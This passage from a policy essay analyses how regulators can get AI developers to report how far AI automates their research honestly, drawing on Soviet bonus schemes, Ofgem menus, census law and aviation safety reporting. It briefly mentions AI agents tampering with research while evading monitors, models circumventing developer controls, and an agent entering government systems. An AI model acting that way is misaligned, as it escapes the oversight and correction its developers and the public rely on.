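| Five-year average sets five years | 0.52$c$ to 0.76$c$ | 3.2 to 5.6 | 0.01$c$ to 0.19$c$ |
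| Yearly updating after a five-year delay | 0.52$c$ | 3.2 | 0.01$c$ |

The delay halves how much a patient developer understates. For a developer with a discount rate of 100%, it removes almost all of the future cost. Even a one-year delay would halve that developer's future cost, but it would reduce a patient developer's by only 9%.

The delay that provides this benefit also postpones obligations. Under a five-year delay, a developer that reported 26% in 2026 would face no obligations based on that figure until 2032. By then the regulator would also have five newer reports that it had promised not to use yet. An electricity regulator can accept this delay because a network that could run on \$90 million a year in 2026 can probably still do so a few years later, and the worst result of waiting is that customers pay too much. A 2026 automation figure, however, might be almost useless for judging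 a developer in 2032, and the regulator would be under great pressure to use the newer reports. A delay of a year or two would be easier to keep to and would still give considerable reassurance to a developer in a hurry.

### Bonuses for an accurate forecast

The regulator can instead offer a menu of several sets of terms, designed so that each company does best by choosing the one that fits its true situation. The company's choice then reveals what it knows about that situation.

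Soviet planners introduced a scheme of this kind in 1971. Weitzman analysed it five years later. The planners gave each factory a tentative target $T_0$ and a bonus $B_0$ for meeting it. The factory could then choose its own target $T$, and the bonus depended on both that target and its eventual output $y$:

$$B=\begin{cases}B_0+\beta(T-T_0)+\alpha(y-T) & \text{if } y\ge T\\[4pt] B_0+\beta(T-T_0)-\gamma(T-y) & \text{if } y<T\end{cases}$$

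The scheme needs $\alpha<\beta<\gamma$, so that the factory earns more for a unit it promised than for one beyond its promise, and loses more by failing to deliver a promised unit than it earned by promising it. Soviet guidelines required $\alpha$ to be at least 30% below $\beta$, and $\gamma$ to be at least 30% above it.

Suppose the tentative target is 100 tonnes with a bonus of 1,000 roubles, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 7, 10 and 13 roubles a tonne. A factory that knows it can make 120 tonnes gets 1,200 roubles if it chooses a target of 120. It gets 1,140 if it keeps the target at 100 and makes 120, or if it chooses a target of 140 and falls 20 short.

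A factory that is unsure of its output has to weigh the two kinds of error. Raising its target by one tonne gains it $\beta-\alpha$ if output turns out above the target and loses it $\gamma-\beta$ if output falls below. It does best to choose the target at which the chance of reaching it is

$$\frac{\gamma-\beta}{\gamma-\alpha}$$

With the numbers above, this is one half, so the factory promises its median output. Planners could raise $\gamma$ if they wanted promises that were more likely to be kept, perhaps because other factories depended on the goods.

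Weitzman thought the scheme clever but withheld judgement until there was evidence of how it worked in practice. Some factories reportedly had trouble understanding it, and the authorities had a history of adjusting bonus rules to even out payments between enterprises.

### Ofgem's menu

Ofgem, the energy regulator that succeeded Littlechild's office, used a menu called the information quality incentive. According to the AER, Ofgem made its own forecast of what a network needed to spend. The network could then accept a demanding spending target and keep a large share of any saving, or take an easier target and keep a smaller share.

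An invented example shows how such a menu can reward an honest forecast. The regulator estimates that a network needs to spend 100. It sets the allowance as a weighted average of its own estimate (75%) and the network's forecast (25%), so forecasts of 100, 120 and 140 give allowances of 100, 105 and 110. The network keeps 40%, 30% or 20%, respectively, of any underspend and bears the same share of any overspend. The regulator also adds 2.5 to the reward for a forecast of 100 and subtracts 3.5 from the reward for a forecast of 140. The table shows each network's total reward.

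| Forecast | Spends 100 | Spends 120 | Spends 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | −5.5 | −13.5 |
| 120 | 1.5 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| 140 | −1.5 | −5.5 | −9.5 |

A network does best to forecast what it will spend, whether that is 100, 120 or 140. A network with higher costs still loses money, but it loses less by forecasting them accurately.

The menu leads the network to forecast honestly, but it doesn't make the regulator's estimate more accurate. A network that will spend 120 loses 4.5 if the regulator's estimate is 100. If the estimate is 120 and the regulator scales the menu to match, the same network gains 3. The network therefore has a strong reason to raise the estimate before it sees the menu, and spending more in earlier periods is one of the easiest ways to do so.

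Ofgem's *Business plans and totex incentive workshop* (2018) considered a simpler menu that company forecasts could influence less. It would have dropped the 75/25 weighting and been published in advance. Ofgem eventually replaced the menu. According to the AER, Ofgem now lets networks keep 50% of savings on costs it can estimate with confidence and 15% on other costs, and relies more on comparing companies. The AER cited Ofgem's experience when it decided not to use a menu.

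### A menu of burdens for AI developers

An AI regulator would impose burdens instead of awarding bonuses, so its menu has to reverse the Soviet one. Suppose each developer forecasts its automation figure for the coming year, and an independent evaluator measures the result at the end. The regulator imposes one unit of burden for each point forecast. It adds 1.5 units for each point by which the result exceeds the forecast and subtracts 0.5 units for each point by which it falls short.

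A developer whose true figure will be 30 faces these burdens:

| Forecast | Charge for the forecast | Correction after measurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | +7.5 | 32.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 35 | 35 | −2.5 | 32.5 |

A developer does best to forecast accurately. If it is uncertain, it does best to forecast its median result, as the Soviet factory did. A regulator more worried about unexpected automation could raise the charge for exceeding a forecast from 1.5 to 3. The developer would then forecast a figure it had only a 20% chance of exceeding.

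The burden could be audit hours or oversight staff, but duties such as a ban on a particular kind of training are hard to divide into units or give back. Part of the burden also falls due after the year ends, when a small developer might no longer exist to meet it.

The menu depends on independent measurement. If the developer measured its own result, it could forecast 22, report 22 and have a burden of 22 while its true figure was 30. If each unit of burden cost \$1 million, and prestige and misreporting were valued as before, it would understate by eight points, compared with 6.3 under yearly updating, because it would avoid the charge immediately instead of in later years. An evaluator who checked only that the result matched the forecast would make this worse, since both figures would be wrong by the same amount.

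A regulator with a reliable independent measurement could simply impose one unit of burden for each measured point, and the developer's burden would again be 30. The menu adds an honest forecast at the start of the year. If the forecast rose from 30 to 60, the regulator would have months to find evaluators or check the developer's security before the automation arrived.

The ratchet returns as soon as the regulator bases one year's menu on the previous year's. Soviet planners seem to have understood this, because they intended to fix the bonus terms for an entire five-year plan. However, their instructions contained vague provisions for changing targets in unusual circumstances. Weitzman concluded that the longer lag between revisions made the ratchet much weaker but did not eliminate it, since a factory that did conspicuously well could still expect a harder target later.

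Suppose the AI regulator uses the yearly updating rule to add a fixed burden to next year's menu, based on this year's forecast. A developer that forecasts one point too low loses half a unit under the menu but saves 0.83 of a unit later. It would therefore give the lowest forecast it could defend, and the regulator would no longer learn anything from the menu.

Basing the next menu on the measured result would keep the forecasts accurate, but the developer would then lose 1.83 units per measured point instead of 1. This would give it nearly twice as much reason to automate less or to steer the evaluator towards its own least automated projects. It would forecast the lower result it intended the evaluator to find, so its forecasts would look honest.

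## Limiting what reports may be used for

A menu stops producing honest forecasts once the regulator uses them to set the next menu, and a fixed review period mostly delays the effect of a report. A regulator could instead promise never to use a developer's report to set that developer's obligations. Reporting a higher figure would then do the developer no harm later, however much it valued the future. In the numerical example, the developer would again overstate by two points to gain prestige. If the report was also secret, the developer would gain no prestige from a higher figure and would do best to report the truth.

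### Census forms and pilots' mistakes

Statistical agencies have long made promises like this. American census law bars the Census Bureau from using a company's answers for anything except statistics, and from publishing figures that would identify the company. The broader Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 covers data that other federal agencies collect purely for statistics. It bars any regulatory use that affects an identifiable respondent, and an official who wilfully discloses protected data can go to prison for up to five years.

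Such a promise can leave an unnoticed gap if it doesn't cover the copies that companies keep. The Census Bureau had told companies that nobody could use their answers for taxation, investigation or regulation. But the Federal Trade Commission, while investigating the St. Regis Paper Company's takeovers, demanded the company's own copies of its census forms. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected only the forms in the government's hands. In 1962 Congress extended the protection to companies' copies. An AI developer would keep the records behind its automation index, so a promise that covered only the regulator's copy would leave the same gap.

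Aviation offers a closer precedent, because its regulator also needs to hear about dangers. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, pays for the system, but NASA, which has no such powers, runs it and removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA had tried to collect the reports itself in 1975, but brought in NASA because people were reluctant to report their mistakes to their own regulator.

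FAA regulations forbid the agency to use these reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached. A pilot who reports a violation can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it some other way, such as from radar records. To qualify, the pilot must have filed the report within ten days and have no other violation on record from the previous five years. The violation must have been inadvertent, and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

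These conditions would need rewriting for AI research. Developers automate their research deliberately, so a rule that protected only inadvertent acts would not cover them. Most pilots also report something that is already over, such as a flight at the wrong altitude that landed safely. A developer that reports a high automation figure is describing work that will continue, so its regulator gives up more by promising not to act than an aviation regulator does.

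### What the AI proposals would protect

Confidential reporting keeps a figure from rivals and the public, but it does not remove the ratchet by itself, because the regulator can still raise the obligations in response to the figure. A restriction on use stops the regulator from acting on it.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They suggest starting with how companies divide their computing power, the capital share of research spending, incidents in which AI systems subverted research, and the part AI plays in high-stakes decisions. Their main reasons for confidentiality are commercial sensitivity and privacy. For instance, they rate information about high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy. Confidentiality would meet those concerns, but a department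 that saw each company's figures could still use them to set each company's obligations.

California's law already works somewhat like this for safety incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the public sees only a yearly aggregate of the incident reports, but officials may share the reports themselves with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out the law, says one of the law's aims is to produce evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. A developer therefore has reason to expect its reports to influence future legislation, even though no formula connects the reports to the developer's own duties.

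The Australian government has also considered restricting use. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into several of its systems, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, says that OpenAI learned of the incident in August but did not tell the government until mid-September. On 10 November the government published the recommendations of a review of the incident, including one to explore protections for AI developers and others who report incidents and near misses. These would be modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that such protections restrict when authorities taking enforcement action against a company can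 use information it volunteered.

The same review asked officials to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. A company with something to report would value protection more if the penalties were harsher. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no new duty and set no start date. A parliamentary committee later recommended protecting information that companies are required to report, as well as information they volunteer. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's proposal would bar regulators from using such information to impose penalties, but would let them investigate independently and penalise what they found.

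These Australian proposals all concern penalties. A developer that reports that AI leads 60% of its research hasn't admitted to breaking a rule, so there is nothing to fine. But it has reason to fear heavier duties next year, and a rule against using its report in enforcement would not stop the regulator from imposing them. To remove the ratchet, the rule would have to forbid using a report to set the developer's obligations, which would make it more like census law than like most protections for people who report incidents.

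### One standard from everyone's reports

Aggregating reports can limit their use without relying on the regulator's restraint. Suppose a separate body collects reports from five developers and gives the regulator only their average. The regulator cannot single out a developer based on a report it has never seen. If every developer's obligations follow the equally weighted average, the future cost of a developer's own report falls from 0.83*c* to 0.17*c*. With the costs used earlier, this is slightly less than the prestige gained from the report, so the developer overstates by 0.3 points instead of understating by 6.3.

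The result depends on developers having equal weight in the average and acting separately. If one large developer had half the weight, its future cost would be 0.42*c* and it would understate by 2.2 points. If all five agreed to keep their figures low, they would save as much together as they could under separate standards, and each would again do best to understate by 6.3 points. Five companies that meet regularly to discuss safety would have many chances to reach such an agreement.

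Publishing only an average of so few figures may not keep them secret either. Suppose five developers' figures average 30, a sixth developer joins, and the average rises to 32 while the others' figures stay the same. Anyone can work out that the sixth reported 42. For this reason, statistical agencies often withhold totals that cover only a few companies.

A regulator could remove the remaining incentive to understate by basing each developer's obligations on the average of the other four developers' reports, so that its own report would have no effect on its obligations. But this would distribute the obligations badly, as the table shows for five developers that all report honestly.

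| True figure | Obligations from its own report | Obligations from the average of all five | Obligations from the average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 32.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 25 |

The developer that automates least gets the heaviest obligations, because leaving out its own low figure raises the average. A common standard avoids this reversal but is still too strict for the developer at 10 and too lenient for the one at 50. An average is therefore more useful for deciding what every developer should do, or how many inspectors a government needs, than for deciding which developer needs closer supervision.

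### Triggers outside the report

A regulator can also tie obligations to something other than the reports. Australia has not yet chosen its measure, but Piper Alderman lists computing power, model capability and revenue among the possibilities. A developer would gain nothing under such a rule by misreporting its automation index, but each of these triggers misses much of what the index measures.

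The Californian and European thresholds count the operations used to train a model. They do not count the computing power a developer uses to run AI agents on research, although that use should grow as AI takes over the work. Better algorithms also let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed halves every year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today will take 0.75 × 10^26 in two years, which is below California's threshold. If research automation succeeds, it could speed up this decline, so that the law no longer covers a developer. LawAI expects models below the threshold to overtake today's best models soon, and recommends that California make leading developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

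Revenue is easier to verify, since companies' accountants and auditors already measure it. It gives a rough idea of whether a company can afford heavy obligations, but little information about how the company does its research. A well-funded laboratory could keep its best model for internal use, have it do most of the research, and sell almost nothing.

**Independent tests.** A test run by the regulator comes closer, because it measures whether a model can do research tasks. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why test scores may mislead. Tests usually have clear goals, while real research involves ambiguous aims, longer projects and coordination between people. Most tests examine AI agents working alone, although companies may use them alongside staff. The questions may have leaked into the model's training data, and models can quickly reach the top of a scale, which then no longer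 distinguishes between them.

A test also measures what a model can do, while an automation index measures what the company lets it do. Two developers with equally capable models could get the same test score even if only one requires a person to approve every experiment. A regulator could measure this difference better by looking at permissions. Chan and colleagues propose that companies list which actions AI systems may take with different amounts of human approval. A developer whose systems could start a large training run without human approval could face extra duties, and an inspector could check this against the company's access controls. The developer could avoid the duties honestly by requiring approval, although the approver might accept every request without reading it.

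**A legislated timetable** sets obligations by date, so a sudden jump in automation does not change them until the legislature meets again.

None of these triggers fully separates the reports from policy. A legislature that reads in 2027 that developers have automated most of their research may lower the computing threshold or bring the timetable forward. Every developer, including those that reported low figures, would then face heavier obligations. Each developer would influence the result much less than under a rule based on its own report, but the industry as a whole would still have a reason to look less automated.

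### When a protected report reveals a danger

The most serious objection to restricting use is that a regulator may learn of a danger from a report it has promised not to act on. Suppose a developer reports that AI agents now run nearly all the work on its next model, and that its monitors missed several attempts to tamper with the results. A regulator that kept its promise would have to leave the developer's obligations as they were. If something then went wrong, the public would discover that officials had known about the danger for months.

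One option is to let the regulator act only on evidence from a source other than the report, as the Australian committee recommends. The effect of this rule depends on whether inspectors may use the report to decide where to look. Suppose that routine inspections have a 10% chance each year of finding a particular problem, and that inspectors who have read the report have a 90% chance. If they may read it, reporting the problem makes discovery nine times as likely, which gives the developer a strong reason not to report it. If they may not, reporting adds no risk, but the regulator may wait ten years on average for independent evidence of a problem it already knows about.

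American criminal courts deal with a similar problem when the government forces a witness to testify in exchange for immunity. If prosecutors later charge the witness, they must prove that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of the testimony. An AI regulator could keep the reports in a separate office, as aviation does by having NASA collect its safety reports, so that inspectors could prove their evidence came from elsewhere. This would work best for a regulator that inspects often and has good access to developers' systems, but such a regulator would also need the reports least.

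A regulator could instead promise to limit the fines and costs it imposes in response to a report, but not its safety measures. It could still stop a dangerous training run the day after reading about it, but it could not fine the developer for what the report revealed. LawAI suggests a mild version, in which the European Commission's AI Office could announce that it will treat companies as acting in good faith if they report all their incidents, and will focus on monitoring them rather than punishing them.

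This promise is much safer for the public, but its protection is weakest against the obligations developers may fear most. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a committee of British MPs wants a new regulator whose powers would include pausing risky training, blocking a model's release and suspending a service. A large developer could more easily pay an ordinary fine than accept a long pause. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Bot Mutiny, said that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". If he is right, a promise not to fine them would also be worth little to them.

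The effect on reports depends on how much of an obligation's cost the regulator can waive. Suppose that each point costs the developer \$1 million a year, with \$0.7 million going to safety measures and \$0.3 million to fees and audits that the regulator promises to waive after a candid report. The future cost of a higher report then falls from about \$833,000 to \$583,000, and the understatement falls from 6.3 points to 3.8. If the regulator can instead waive \$0.7 million of the \$1 million, the understatement falls to half a point. The regulator could waive a larger share if it paid for audits and security inspections itself.

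With compensation, the regulator could impose safety measures after a candid report and then repay the developer part of their cost. In the numerical example, the regulator would have to repay 76% of the cost of every obligation to make the future cost of a higher report equal the prestige it earns. A developer with 30 points of obligations would bear \$7.2 million a year and the public would pay \$22.8 million. If the reports were secret and earned no prestige, the public would pay the whole cost.

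Few voters would want public money to go to the companies that had automated their research the most. Compensation also weakens an honest reason for restraint, because a developer that automated less would mainly be saving the public's money rather than its own. The regulator would also have to work out what a safety measure had cost. If approval of a model took two months, the developer could claim losses of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the company could easily check. Compensation is therefore more practical for audits, which produce invoices, than for delays.

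Waivers and compensation can reduce the burden of reporting when the obligations are mostly audits and paperwork. When the obligation is a pause, the regulator has to either accept some understatement in the reports or get its evidence from other sources.

### How a broad exception restores the ratchet

A regulator that promises to ignore reports will probably want an exception for serious danger. Suppose that the law lets it use a report whenever "public safety requires it". The words set no clear limit, so a developer has to guess how often the regulator will rely on them. If it expects a point in its report to affect its obligations with probability *p*, the future cost of that point is *p* times the cost without any promise:

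$$F=p\,\frac{c\lambda}{\rho+\lambda}$$

The table uses the same costs as before. A minus sign means that the developer overstates.

| Chance that the regulator uses the report | Future cost of one more point | Understatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −2.0 |
| 10% | 0.08*c* | −1.2 |
| 24% | 0.20*c* | 0 |
| 50% | 0.42*c* | 2.2 |
| 90% | 0.75*c* | 5.5 |
| 100% | 0.83*c* | 6.3 |

Developers would differ in how likely they thought the regulator was to invoke public safety. A developer at 20% automation might put the chance at 10%, while one at 60% might put it at 90%. The first would report 21.2 and the second 54.5. The exception would therefore distort reports most where the regulator most needed them to be accurate. The second developer would understate even more if it thought a lower figure would make the regulator less likely to invoke the exception.

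Developers would also learn from how the regulator treated their competitors. If a single use of the exception raised the expected chance from 10% to 50%, each developer's next report would fall by 3.3 points, even if that developer had done nothing dangerous.

Without the exception, developers would expect the regulator to break its promise in an emergency, and they could not predict what it would count as one. A promise with a narrow exception could be more believable. LawAI argues that California should define reportable incidents by observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, because judgements about whether risk has increased are too uncertain. A legislature could define the exception in the same way. The regulator could then act on a report that described such an event, but not on a high automation figure alone.

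This would give developers a reason to leave those events out of their reports, and perhaps to avoid looking for them. LawAI therefore recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It would also help if the protection lapsed only after someone other than the regulator, such as a judge, agreed that the event had occurred.

### Who can make the promise

A legislature can make a stronger promise than a regulator, because a statute binds the agencies under it and a company could sue if a regulator used its report unlawfully. But a later legislature can repeal the protection, and may do so even for reports already filed. In 1942, for example, Congress let other departments use census records for the war effort. The following year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington.

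One defence is to keep nothing that a later government could use. NASA returns the part of each form that identifies the pilot, so for most reports it has no name to hand over. A body that collected automation figures could likewise calculate the average and destroy the individual reports, but it would have to audit them first because nobody could check them afterwards.

A statute also binds only the government that passes it. California could promise not to use a developer's report, but if it shared the report with federal officials, the developer would need a promise from them too. A change of control in Congress could matter more to the developer than California's promise.

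**An agency rule** is easier to obtain but can also be repealed more easily. The FAA's ban on using pilots' reports is a formal regulation. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court can review before it can repeal a regulation, so companies get some warning. The FAA's promise to waive penalties is in an advisory circular, which the agency can change more easily. LawAI's suggestion for the AI Office would also rest on guidance, which does not bind the courts. New leaders appointed after an election could withdraw such guidance within weeks, before a developer had finished its next report.

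A contract can make the government pay damages if the legislature later changes the law, though it cannot prevent the change. In the 1980s, American banking regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, which left many of the banks with less capital than regulators required. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

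An AI regulator could sign a similar contract, promising to compensate a developer if a later law used the developer's reports to increase its obligations. The regulator would need legal authority to make that promise, and courts are reluctant to find that a government has given up its power to protect the public. The contract would also make it more expensive for a future government to pass a safety law, even if voters had elected it to do so. Compensation for extra audits would be easier to defend than compensation for having to halt dangerous training.

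**Reputation** can support a promise that no court would enforce, because a regulator that breaks its word may receive less candid reports afterwards. Ekmekci and colleagues list changes of leadership among the reasons promises fail, and a public regulator changes leaders often. An official who expects to leave after the next election has little to gain from reports that arrive in five years. Developers may trust her because of how she treated them, but they would have to judge her successor afresh, perhaps after he campaigned on a promise to be tough on AI companies. Long, staggered terms for the regulator's board would help, because some of the people who made the promise would still be in office to keep it.
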